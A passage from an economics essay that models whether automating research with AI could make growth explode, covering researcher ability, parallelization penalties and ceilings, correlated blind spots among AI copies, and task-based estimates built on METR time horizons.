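In every row, allowing for selection makes predicted long-run growth about 1.85 times as high. Even so, two economies starting with the same income per person and growing at 0.58% and 1.08% a year would still take 138 years to differ by a factor of two.

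The multiple is uncertain because Ekerdt and Wu also describe the number of researchers as having grown sixfold, which would be about 3.1% a year. At that rate, with the same fall in ability, long-run growth would be 1.6 times as high.

In the middle row, β drops below 1, so with λ at 1, a headcount feedback of 1 would be enough for growth to accelerate if the extra researchers were as good as the existing ones. The same feedback would not be enough if productivity grew at 1% a year. The correction could therefore move an economy across the explosion threshold, depending on which measure of productivity is correct.

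The spending data of Bloom and colleagues would not show this decline because, as Ekerdt and Wu point out, dividing spending by an average wage hides both declines and improvements in quality. The right divisor would be the wage for a fixed amount of ability, which nobody can observe without already knowing how able researchers are.

Selection and a λ below 1, which people often explain by duplicated work, both reduce the return to adding researchers. Selection does so only while researchers' share of the workforce grows, whereas a λ below 1 does so for as long as their number grows. Earnings data can help distinguish the two, because selection makes researchers' earnings more unequal and a low λ does not.

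### How far to trust the estimate

In a July 2026 update that covers four more years, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) estimate that ability fell by 52.6% between 1960 and 2021, about the same annual rate as before. The estimate hardly changes when they adjust earnings for gender and race. The trends look similar among researchers aged 35 or under, so older researchers benefiting from past successes are unlikely to explain the growing inequality.

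The model attributes the whole rise in earnings inequality among graduates to selection. But American wages also became more unequal for other reasons, and inequality rose among workers without degrees too, though by less. Allowing for other causes reduces the estimated fall in ability, but by less than one might expect. In a simplified version of the model, with selection into college only, ability falls by 55% if selection explains the whole rise in inequality, 45% if it explains half, and 36% if it explains a quarter.

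A more important assumption is that general ability does not affect which graduates become researchers. Under this assumption, when weaker students start going to college, the average ability of researchers falls as much as that of other graduates. In reality, doctoral programmes and laboratories choose among graduates and can keep choosing the best. If researchers had always been the people with the highest general ability in the country, the same rise in the research share would have lowered their average ability by about 30%, and predicted long-run growth would be about 1.3 times as high instead of 1.85 times.

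Test scores offer some support for Ekerdt and Wu on this point. Two long-running American surveys, begun in 1979 and 1997, recorded young people's scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test and followed their careers. Ekerdt and Wu find that scientists and engineers had lower and more widely spread scores in the later survey than in the earlier one, while other workers' scores showed no such change. They also note that the average IQ of new doctoral students in Denmark dropped substantially when the government expanded PhD places after 2002. Weaker candidates must be entering for some reason other than selection on general ability, although the survey evidence covers scientists and engineers, a wider group than researchers.

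Patent data suggest the same trend but are harder to interpret. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 42% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the date, technology and team size. As Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge, later inventors may have been less experienced rather than less able, and the growing burden of knowledge could produce the same pattern.

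Earnings may also be a poor measure of research ability. Ideas are nonrival, so most of the benefit of a discovery may go to people who never pay the discoverer. If that is especially true of the best researchers, pay understates how much better they are, and dilution was worse than estimated. But pay also rewards skills such as negotiation, which may have little to do with discovery, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

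Finally, the estimate covers only the change in who does research. The model holds the population's distribution of ability fixed, so it leaves out anything that made the same kind of person a better researcher in 2017 than in 1960, such as better schooling. The average researcher could have improved overall despite the dilution. Improvements worth 0.6% a year would have offset about half of the dilution and raised β in the middle row of the table to about 1.35, back above 1.

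### Talent that goes elsewhere

The ablest-first assumption fails most obviously when able people can earn more doing something else. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, distinguish between work that creates wealth and rent-seeking, which transfers existing wealth. Talented people go wherever their ability earns most, and if that is litigation or seeking political favours, the economy loses their inventions. The loss is large in their model because the ablest entrepreneur determines the rate of progress, and everyone else copies the result. They found that countries with more engineering students grew faster and countries with more law students grew more slowly. This is weak evidence of cause and effect, since a growing economy also needs more engineers, and many lawyers help businesses to work together.

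Such a loss could leave the number of researchers unchanged. Suppose k is 2 in the Pareto formula, the ablest tenth of researchers leave for rent-seeking, and the next-ablest people outside research take their places. Research input then falls by 27%. With λ = θ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, technology is eventually about 9% lower than it would have been.

Other people never reach the point of choosing whether to do research. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Bell, Chetty and colleagues linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half. For children in New York City, the records also included maths scores from third grade, at about age eight. Differences in these scores accounted for less than a third of the gap between rich and poor. Among children from rich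 families, high scorers were much more likely than others to become inventors, but among poor children the difference was far smaller.

Bell and colleagues attribute much of the gap to exposure, meaning contact with inventors while growing up. Among people living in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and those from Minneapolis, a centre for medical devices, were especially likely to patent in that field. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if they grew up near women who invented in it, but growing up near male inventors had no such effect. General advantages, such as good schools, would not explain effects this specific.

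Bell and colleagues calculate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from well-off families. The additional inventors would not necessarily be weaker than existing ones. Inventors from the excluded groups had patents and incomes similar to those of other inventors. If barriers stopped only marginal candidates, the few who got through should have been unusually good, so the barriers seem to keep out potential stars as well.

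In a companion paper, *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?* (2019), Bell and colleagues argue that tax cuts would increase innovation only slightly. Tax cuts don't affect people who have never considered inventing, and they have little influence on stars, who would earn enough to make invention worthwhile even at a higher tax rate. The people who respond are those close to indifferent about becoming inventors, and their inventions tend to matter least. A tax cut could therefore increase headcount noticeably more than research input.

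In a model fitted to Danish data, Akcigit, Pearce and Prato (2024) find that research subsidies do more for growth when the government also subsidizes higher education, because talented young people from poor families can then become researchers.

### Falling barriers and long-run growth

Some barriers have already fallen. In the United States, 94% of doctors and lawyers were white men in 1960, compared with 62% in 2010. Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues (2019), in *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth*, assume that the groups' relative talent for these professions did not change, so the shift shows how many able women and black men had been in the wrong jobs. They estimate that better allocation of talent explains between 20% and 40% of the growth in output per person over those fifty years. The estimate covers what people produce in their own occupations and excludes any effect of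 better researchers on the supply of ideas.

White male graduates are still more likely than white female graduates to do research, but the gap has narrowed. In Ekerdt and Wu's data, 10.3% of the men and 2.6% of the women did research in 1960, compared with 7.1% and 3.2% in 2021.

Removing a barrier to research jobs can raise either the number of researchers or their average quality without lowering the other. Suppose two groups of equal size have the same distribution of ability, and only one of them may do research. If the second group is allowed in and the number of research jobs stays the same, those jobs can go to the ablest people from a pool twice as large. With k = 2, average quality then rises by 41%. If the number of jobs doubles instead, average quality stays the same and research input doubles.

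Either way, the gain happens once. With the exponents used here, a 41% improvement in quality eventually makes technology about 11% better than it would have been. If the barrier takes fifty years to disappear, growth is up to 0.2 percentage points a year faster over that period, then returns to its old rate. Even if the fourfold increase in inventors that Bell and colleagues describe quadrupled research input overnight, growth would rise only briefly, from 1.25% to about 3.5% a year. Technology would end up 54% better, and growth would drift back to 1.25% because there would be no more capable people left to admit to research.

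## Whether better researchers face the penalty for working in parallel

Doubling the number of researchers may not double the rate of progress, even if the new researchers are as able as the existing ones. With λ at 0.75, it raises the rate by 68%. If better researchers face the same penalty, θ equals λ, and doubling everyone's quality also raises the rate by 68%. If they escape it entirely, θ is 1 and the rate doubles.

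Economists often call the penalty "stepping on toes". It arises because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating, and because some steps can't begin until others finish. The equation combines these problems into one exponent, although a better researcher may avoid only some of them.

### Duplicated searches

Suppose 100 researchers search independently for the same idea, and each has a 1% chance of finding it this year. The chance that they all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If several of them find it, the extra discoveries add nothing.

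With 200 searchers, the chance of success rises to 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With 100 searchers who each have a 2% chance, it is 1 − 0.98^100, also about 87%. Doubling either the number of searchers or their quality raises the chance of success by 37% rather than 100%, so the penalty is the same for both.

Doubling the number of searchers has nearly the same effect as doubling each one's chance of success. This is because the chance of discovery is close to 1 − e^(−Lp), where L is the number of searchers and p is each one's chance, so only the product Lp matters. The penalty is larger when the discovery was already likely. If each searcher has a 1% chance, going from 10 searchers to 20 raises the chance of discovery by about 90%, while going from 500 to 1,000 adds almost nothing.

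If 100 researchers in a field each pick one of 100 equally promising problems at random and solve it, they solve about 63 different problems. If they had agreed in advance who would work on what, they would have solved all 100. Researchers can avoid this duplication if they know what everyone else is working on, but not just by solving more problems a year.

### When better researchers have better ideas

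In the search for a single idea, quality meant a higher chance of success. Quality could also mean better ideas. Suppose the value of each idea is a random draw from a normal distribution, and only the best idea matters, because everyone can use it. The table shows the expected value of the best idea, in standard deviations above the original average.

| Ideas drawn | Expected best |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
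| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000, with the average one standard deviation higher | 4.2 |
| 1,000, with twice the spread | 6.5 |

An increase in the average quality of ideas raises the quality of the best one by the same amount, but producing ten times as many ideas raises it by only 0.6 standard deviations. Matching a one-standard-deviation increase in the average would take roughly fifty times as many ideas.

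Standard deviations don't convert directly into technology, so these numbers don't give values for λ and θ. We can calculate both if the distribution of idea values has a Pareto tail and progress is proportional to the value of the best idea. The expected best of n draws then grows in proportion to n^(1/k), where a higher k means fewer extreme values, so λ is 1/k. Doubling the value of every draw doubles the best one, so θ is 1. A λ of 0.75 corresponds to a k of 4/3.

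Better researchers avoid the penalty for working in parallel only if their best ideas improve. If they just stop having the worse half of their ideas, the best of 1,000 ideas will be about as good as the best of 2,000 ordinary ones, so the improvement is worth no more than doubling the number of researchers.

Whether the penalty applies to researcher quality therefore depends on what quality means. If better researchers make more attempts, or are more likely to succeed with each attempt at something others are also trying, θ equals λ. If their best ideas are more valuable, θ can be close to 1 even when λ is much lower. Models of AI research usually don't make this distinction. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the amount of work AI systems do from the range of tasks they can perform, but applies the same λ to the combined research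 output.

### Coordination and steps that must happen in order

Better researchers avoid the coordination part of the penalty more easily than the other parts. Suppose everyone on a team spends 0.2% of their working time keeping up with each colleague. In a team of 100, coordination takes about 20% of everyone's time, which leaves the equivalent of 80 full-time researchers. A team of 200 has the equivalent of 120, only 50% more. Beyond 250 people, each new member reduces the team's total output. Doubling the quality of the original 100 doubles their output, because it adds no colleagues to keep up with.

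Real organizations reduce the penalty by dividing into groups, so that not everyone has to talk to everyone else. Researchers who are better because they are more specialized may need more coordination, like the inventors in Benjamin Jones's patent data who depended on larger teams.

Steps that must happen in order limit how much adding people can speed up work, which programmers know as Amdahl's law. MetPX's *Amdahl's Law Applied*, part of the documentation for a software project, explains that even infinitely many processors can't speed a program up beyond the limit set by its sequential part. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, 100 workers finish 9.2 times as fast as one, 200 finish 9.6 times as fast, and no number finishes more than ten times as fast.

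A researcher who reasons faster can shorten sequential steps that consist of reasoning, but not those that consist of waiting for cells to grow. Good judgement might still save time in the second case by reducing the number of experiments needed from, say, ten to four. Extra researchers could save that time only by running experiments simultaneously instead of using the results of each to plan the next.

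Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. *Scalable problems and memory bounded speedup* (Sun and Ni, 1992) also analyses cases in which a larger computer takes on a larger problem. Similarly, extra researchers can start new projects instead of crowding into old ones, but this helps less when the new projects need results that the old ones haven't produced yet.

### A ceiling on usable research

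With a constant λ, technology can advance at any speed if there are enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He gives the example of a team trying to reduce the cost of making robots in a factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them run more tests at once, but someone would have to build it first.

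Trammell, who is head of economics at the research organization Epoch AI, calls tools like this parallelization technology. It includes anything that helps people or AI systems divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results, such as software that lets a team of AI agents work on one project. In his model, usable research input is the smaller of two quantities:

usable input = min(R, P)

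R is the research input available, and P is the most input that current parallelization technology can use. Adding researchers beyond P has no effect until someone raises P.

Trammell thinks that R has usually been the smaller of the two in the past, so the historical record shows little about P. The ceiling could start to matter once AI systems do all the research, because better software could then increase R very quickly. He describes three cases:

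- If P grows at least as fast as R, the usual model still applies.
- If P grows more slowly than R but faster than the technological frontier, growth still explodes, but later.
- If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

In a simple version of the model, a 1% rise in technology raises P by π%. Once R exceeds P, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λπ − β), so growth accelerates only if λπ is above β. The table uses λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5 and assumes that research input rises one for one with technology, which puts the economy above the explosion threshold when there is no ceiling.

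| Growth of the ceiling, π | Effect on the growth rate |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | doubles each time technology improves 16-fold |
| 0.8 | doubles each time technology improves about 1,000-fold |
| 0.67 | stays constant |
| 0.5 | halves each time technology improves 256-fold |

So if AI software has improved faster than the research input used to produce it, that usually suggests an explosion would follow automation, but the ceiling could still prevent one. If software has improved more slowly, an explosion with fixed inputs is impossible in Trammell's model, as it is in the usual model.

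AI systems could begin with a much higher ceiling than people because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs, without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in P, but the ceiling would still be finite. AI developers also couldn't avoid the problem by trying every possible AI model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power 10 trillion versions, and storing them would take more space than light could cross in the age of the universe.

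Better techniques can raise such a limit greatly. The trade publication I-Connect007 reports that after decades of work on a common algorithm for the max-flow problem, the best parallel version ran only eight times as fast on 256 processors. A new system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran 322 times as fast. Since that is more than the number of processors, some of the gain must have come from something besides dividing up the work. The example shows that P can jump, but it is weak evidence of how fast P would rise across the whole of AI research.

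Trammell's model also assumes that extra research input can't substitute at all for missing parallelization technology. In practice, surplus AI systems might double-check results or pursue unlikely ideas, which would raise output somewhat above the limit set by a strict minimum of the two.

### Whether quality counts towards the ceiling

Trammell notes that automation could speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of AI researchers. Each AI system could become more intelligent much faster than people do, for instance by developing better judgement about which research is worth doing. Developers could also make a group of AI systems think in more varied ways. And unlike human researchers, AI systems would presumably not leave to start competing companies.

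Adding this to the model means deciding what the ceiling limits. It could apply to the number of researchers, for instance because coordinating too many of them is impossible. Better researchers then still speed up progress when the ceiling binds, and growth accelerates if

λπ + θξ > β

In the last row of the table, the ceiling rises too slowly to cause acceleration on its own. With θ at 0.75, a quality feedback ξ above 0.17 would make up the difference, which means each doubling of software quality would have to make every AI system about 12% better at research.

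The ceiling could instead apply to qL, total research effort. Better researchers would then use up capacity just as additional researchers do, and would help only if they also raised P. This is more plausible when the bottleneck is a week-long computation that everybody has to wait for. Trammell's list of other routes suggests that he has the first interpretation in mind, at least for improvements in judgement.

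### When each doubling helps less

MacAskill and Moorhouse raise a milder version of the same concern in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where they try a logarithmic rule as an alternative to a constant λ. They suggest that a growing AI workforce would do the most parallelizable tasks first, leaving tasks that are increasingly hard to divide.

Under this rule, λ equals one divided by the logarithm of research input. With units chosen so that λ starts at 0.75, it falls to about 0.06 after a ten-million-fold increase in research. Each doubling of research adds the same 0.78 percentage points to annual growth, so growth has no ceiling, but the proportional increase in the speed of progress shrinks from 52% for the first doubling to only 4% for a doubling at the end.

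This version also leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Putting β back gives

g = C ln(R) A^(−β)

where C is a constant. If research input rises as any fixed power of technology, ln(R) rises only with the logarithm of technology, while A^β rises as a power. The power eventually wins, so growth eventually slows down however strong the headcount feedback is, as long as β is above zero. More researchers can then produce a temporary acceleration but never an unlimited one.

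Better researchers can still produce one if quality multiplies the whole expression, for example by making the best ideas more valuable. The condition is then θξ > β. If quality only counts as more research input inside the logarithm, better researchers fail to produce one for the same reason that more researchers do.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the logarithm only as an illustration, but Chan and colleagues share the doubt behind it, warning that existing models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour.

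### Able researchers who choose the same problems

Better researchers may duplicate more work than average ones. If they can all see which problems are most important, they may choose the same ones. Fletcher, in *AI-integrated research; a novel tradeoff and partial solution (part 1 of n)*, mentions two teams of economists who asked much the same question about the North American trade agreement NAFTA at about the same time.

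Suppose some problems in the same field of 100 matter more than others. Researchers who can't tell which ones matter choose at random and solve 63. Better researchers recognize the 20 most important problems, choose at random among those, and solve nearly all of them, but about 80 of the 100 researchers duplicate someone else's work. Their better judgement produces more value only if those 20 problems are worth more than about 3.2 times as much as the average problem in the field.

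AI tools could have a similar effect on human researchers. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models the search for hypotheses as predicting which of a vast number of combinations are worth testing. Scientists have traditionally relied on theory or intuition to make these predictions, and now they increasingly use AI. Better predictions move promising candidates up the list, but if everyone uses the same tool, everyone starts with the same candidate. Researchers can avoid this duplication by dividing up the list, which is easy within one organization but difficult between competitors.

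### Copies that share blind spots

Copies of one AI model resemble each other much more than people do. Trammell says that even if every copy of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, the copies' biases would be highly correlated. He suspects that one Einstein and one Bohr made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred Einsteins would have.

In the first search example, each searcher's success was independent of the others'. Suppose instead that half of all ideas lie in a blind spot where no copy can find them, and each copy has a 2% chance of finding any other idea. The average chance is still 1%, but 100 copies now succeed only 43% of the time, compared with 63% for 100 independent searchers. With 1,000 copies the success rate is 50%, and adding more cannot raise it, whereas 1,000 independent searchers would almost certainly succeed.

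Better copies don't necessarily solve this problem. Doubling each copy's chance of finding the ideas within reach raises the success rate of 100 copies from 43% to 49%. Shrinking only the blind spot, from a half to a quarter, raises it to 65%. So improving quality helps most if it lets the copies find ideas that none of them could before.

Human researchers have shared blind spots too, because they read the same textbooks and follow the same fashions. Trammell accepts that today's AI systems are much less varied than a human team of the same size, but expects developers to reverse this eventually because they can alter neural networks far more easily than anyone can alter a brain. Greater variety helped a lot in the model with draws from a normal distribution, where increasing the spread of ideas by 19% raised the best of 1,000 ideas as much as having ten times as many ideas did.

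### Faster thinking

An AI system that thinks ten times as fast as another produces as much thought per day as ten copies of the slower one. Counting it as either ten researchers or one researcher of quality 10 isn't quite right. Speed doesn't improve the ideas that come from a given amount of thought, but a single fast system doesn't have to coordinate with itself. It can also finish a long chain of reasoning, in which each step depends on the last, in a tenth of the time that ten slower copies would need.

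If everything in research happened ten times as fast, including the experiments, a decade of progress would take a year. Researchers would duplicate as much work per discovery as before but make each discovery sooner, so the exponent on speed would be 1 whatever the value of λ. With λ at 0.75, ten times as many researchers would make progress only 5.6 times as fast.

Usually only the thinking speeds up. If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments, thinking ten times as fast makes the project only 1.8 times as fast. Trammell similarly points out that more computing power allows more AI experiments at once, but that completing each one sooner requires a technological advance such as faster chips.

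Economists have rarely modelled these differences. Parker Whitfill, who has estimated how well computing power can replace research labour, acknowledges that his model treats all such labour as equal in skill and speed. He suggests a more general version that would distinguish the number of AI systems, which depends on inference compute, from their quality, which depends on training compute, though it would still not treat speed separately.

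### What the evidence on λ can show

Estimates of λ vary widely. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the results of many earlier studies and found an average of around 0.2, far below the 0.75 that Bloom and colleagues assumed. With a λ of 0.2, doubling research input raises the rate of progress by only 15%. Estimates tend to be higher in studies that measure research input by labour, and there is some evidence of publication bias.

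Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production* why λ is hard to measure. When growth is steady, economists can estimate only the ratio λ/β. To separate the two, they need periods in which research input grew unevenly and, even with noiseless data, at least four observations of the technology level. Real data are noisy, and Erdil and colleagues find that different assumptions about the noise lead to substantially different estimates of λ.

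It is also hard to know what to count as research input. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but gave up because they couldn't find a way to measure all the relevant research. The improvements had come from generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Some economists use patents to measure input, but a change in patent law can alter the number of patents without changing the amount of research. Progress then looks unresponsive to research, and the estimate of λ is too low.

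Erdil and colleagues propose that any measure of research input should at least fit the data better than assuming λ is 0, which would mean research has no effect on progress. They report that often no available measure passes this test. When none does, the data are too weak to tell a λ of 0.5 from one of 0.9, though research may still affect progress.

Even a precise estimate of λ would combine the effects of duplication, coordination and waiting, and it could also include falling ability among new researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse interpret Ekerdt and Wu's results as showing that about half of the apparent penalty comes from this decline in ability. They conclude that λ should be closer to 1 for AI systems, because additional copies are no less able than the first. However, blind spots shared by the copies could lower λ.

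Experiments with AI systems could provide better evidence. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The fixed period would help separate the penalty for parallel work from the rising difficulty of ideas. Repeating the experiment with better agents, while keeping their number constant, would also give an estimate of θ.

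*GitSwarm* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents store their experiments in a shared repository and build on each other's work. The agents improved their results on research tasks lasting several hours, but the paper notes that such an improvement doesn't show how much they gained from earlier discoveries rather than from their own efforts.

The uncertainty about λ matters less for headcount than it seems, because the threshold for ν depends only on the ratio λ/β, but λ matters a great deal for quality if θ differs from it. The next table keeps λ/β at 0.31, the estimate for the whole economy, and shows how strong the quality feedback ξ must be for growth to accelerate when headcount doesn't respond to technology.

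| λ | Implied β | ξ needed if quality faces the full penalty (θ = λ) | ξ needed if quality escapes it (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 3.2 | 0.64 |

A severe parallelization penalty therefore makes better researchers more valuable relative to additional ones, provided that the penalty doesn't apply to quality. If λ is 0.2, a doubling of technology has to make researchers about nine times as good when the penalty applies fully to quality, but only about 56% better when it doesn't apply at all. As before, the required feedback is higher in every row if quality was already rising with technology.

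## Whether many weaker researchers can replace a stronger one

In models that measure research labor in efficiency units, enough novices can replace any expert. For example, if each novice contributes a ten-thousandth as much as the expert, ten thousand novices can replace her.

Tadepalli finds it implausible that many weaker researchers could replace a stronger one in AI research. His example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the efficiency-units assumption is right, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI model could replace a much stronger one.

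A larger human population also has more exceptional people, so population growth didn't raise the question of whether numbers can make up for individual limits. The question matters much more for copies of one AI model, because they all have the same limits.

### Tasks as weak links

Economists can divide research into tasks that only some researchers can do, instead of giving each researcher a single quality. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) do this in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* to study automation. In their model, people can do every research task and machines can do some of them. Progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well output on one task can make up for a lack of output on another. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and the tasks that get done least limit overall progress.

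With σ at 0.5, for example, research output is the harmonic mean of output on the individual tasks. Suppose two tasks are equally important and each has an output of 1, so research output is also 1. If output on one task rises without limit, research output approaches only 2.

Suppose novices can do nine tenths of an expert's tasks. No number of novices can replace her, because without her the remaining tenth never gets done and total output is zero. But if there are enough novices to do everything else, she can spend all her time on that tenth. With σ at 0.5, total research can rise by as much as a hundredfold.

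The general formula for this ceiling is

maximum research output = L h^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of researchers who can do everything and h is the share of tasks that only they can do. If σ is 0, so that every task is needed in fixed proportion, the ceiling in the example is ten times the expert's solo output instead of a hundred.

A single round of automation raises this ceiling once. It lifts the level of technology but leaves long-run growth unchanged, as a one-off improvement in researcher quality does. Aghion, Jones and Jones also consider automation that never stops, with machines taking over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year. If machines are plentiful and headcount grows at n, long-run growth in their model, with λ added, is

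g = λ(n + x/(1−σ)) / β

If σ is 0.5, automating 2% of the remaining tasks each year has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers by 4% a year. With the exponents from earlier sections, technology then grows at 1.25% a year while a constant number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

They treat σ below 1 as the natural case. If σ were above 1, their model would produce explosive growth just from accumulating machines, without any new automation. If σ were exactly 1, automating a large enough share of tasks could cause explosive growth, even if people still did the rest.

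Even a superintelligent AI might leave some tasks slow. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how efficient power plants can become. Aghion, Jones and Jones also point out that AI might escape the burden of knowledge, which comes from the limits of human minds. It could not escape a shortage of undiscovered ideas, since it "would not change what is in the pond." So AI might remove only the part of β that comes from the burden of knowledge.

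### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli applies the task model to AI research, holding the number of human researchers and computing hardware fixed. He separates two kinds of progress, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models.

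The table shows how AI and human labour combine when σ is 0.5. AI labour is in researcher-equivalents, and research output is a multiple of what the people would produce alone.

| AI labour, relative to human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 3.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 99 times | 4.0 | 55 | 100 |
| 999 times | 4.0 | 92.5 | 925 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

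In the first column, increasing AI labour beyond nine times human labour barely raises research output, because people still have to do half the tasks. In the first row, extending AI from 90% to 99% of tasks doesn't raise output at all, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. Output can never exceed total labour, which in that row is ten times human labour.

Output therefore has two upper limits, one set by total labour and the other by the tasks that only people can do. Better technology raises both. Suppose a 1% rise in technology makes AI ν% more numerous on the same hardware and each copy ξ% better at the tasks it already does. AI labour then grows in proportion to A^(ν+ξ). Suppose also that the same 1% rise shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ%, so that the second limit grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, research output follows whichever limit grows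 more slowly. Growth accelerates without limit only if

λ(ν + ξ) > β and λμ/(1−σ) > β

Dividing the left side of each condition by β gives what Tadepalli calls the efficiency returns and the capability returns. Both must be above 1.

If only the efficiency condition holds, AI labour becomes abundant, but the set of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly. People become the bottleneck, and growth slows as ideas get harder to find. If only the capability condition holds, AI can do almost every task, but a nearly fixed amount of AI labour is spread across all of them. This case resembles a semi-endogenous economy whose population has stopped growing.

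Unlike the headcount and quality feedbacks, efficiency returns and capability returns don't add together. If both are 0.6, growth slows, and raising only one of them to 10 would not prevent this.

Neither condition requires AI to take over every task. In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the work, and whether an explosion occurs depends on how quickly their share shrinks. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that hard-to-automate tasks don't necessarily prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

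### Better work on the same task

Tadepalli counts it as an efficiency gain when an AI model writes better code with the same amount of compute, though most people would call the model more capable. He assumes that, within one task, doing outstanding work is equivalent to doing adequate work with less compute, which is why ν and ξ appear as a sum. Quality and numbers are therefore still interchangeable on every task that AI can already do, and the only kind of quality that numbers can't replace is the ability to do new tasks.

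The objection about Radford therefore still applies, but to individual tasks. In the model, if a mediocre AI can choose research directions at all, enough copies of it are as good as one AI that chooses brilliantly. Tadepalli acknowledges this, but finds the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. The model also leaves out an explosion driven by AI with better research judgement than any human, because it counts such judgement only as efficiency.

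How much this matters depends on how finely one divides research into tasks. If choosing directions as well as Radford does is a separate task from choosing them adequately, an AI that learns to do it has gained capability. But the model drops efficiency units only for comparisons between AI and people. It still treats all human researchers as equally good at every task, so enough first-year students could replace Radford.

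### Estimating the two returns

Nobody has published a list of which AI research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own research work into 378 categories but released only totals. Tadepalli instead uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, called the model's time horizon.

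To turn a time horizon into a share of tasks, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He also assumes that the lengths of research tasks, weighted by the hours they take, have a Pareto tail. Each doubling of the horizon then lets AI take over the same fraction of the remaining human work. He estimates that fraction at 60%, using tasks that people completed under timed conditions.

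METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more training compute, which he holds fixed when asking about a software intelligence explosion. By these figures, software progress alone shrinks the human-only share by about 69% a year. With σ at 0.61, this raises the ceiling on research output roughly twentyfold a year. Research staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year, so the ceiling doubles 3.45 times for each doubling of research input.

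Efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year, only slightly faster than staff numbers have grown. Tadepalli gets this figure from a weighted average of four estimates. The most heavily weighted estimate, based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed test score, is 3.2-fold a year. Another, which counts only innovations that help models of every size equally, is about 9% a year. The efficiency returns are 1.07 using the average, but would be about 1.4 using only the first of these estimates and about 0.1 using only the second.

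He then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges meant to cover the published evidence.

| | Baseline | Median of draws | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of draws. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws, so efficiency looks like the more likely bottleneck. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than knowing all the other inputs together would.

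The 49% depends on the input ranges Tadepalli chose and is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He warns that data this noisy can't support a precise probability. The model also includes only inference compute, but a shortage of compute for training new models or running experiments could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held.

The capability estimate is less certain than its baseline suggests. The median of the draws is much lower than the baseline because the baseline values for σ and the Pareto tail are both towards the favourable end of their ranges. Lowering σ to 0 would reduce the capability returns to about 1.35, and using a heavier tail, which Tadepalli gets by fitting to tasks longer than one hour instead of four, would reduce them to about 1.4. Making both changes would reduce them to about 0.5. Only 15 of the timed tasks are longer than four hours and none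 is longer than 18.5, so the fit is poor evidence about projects that last months.

The length of a research task may not determine how hard it is for AI. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring. Deciding which experiment to run next might take an expert ten minutes and still be beyond a model that can complete a well-specified programming task that would take a person a day. If so, a longer time horizon on METR's tasks overstates how many of the expert's tasks AI can take over.

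### The return to more intelligence

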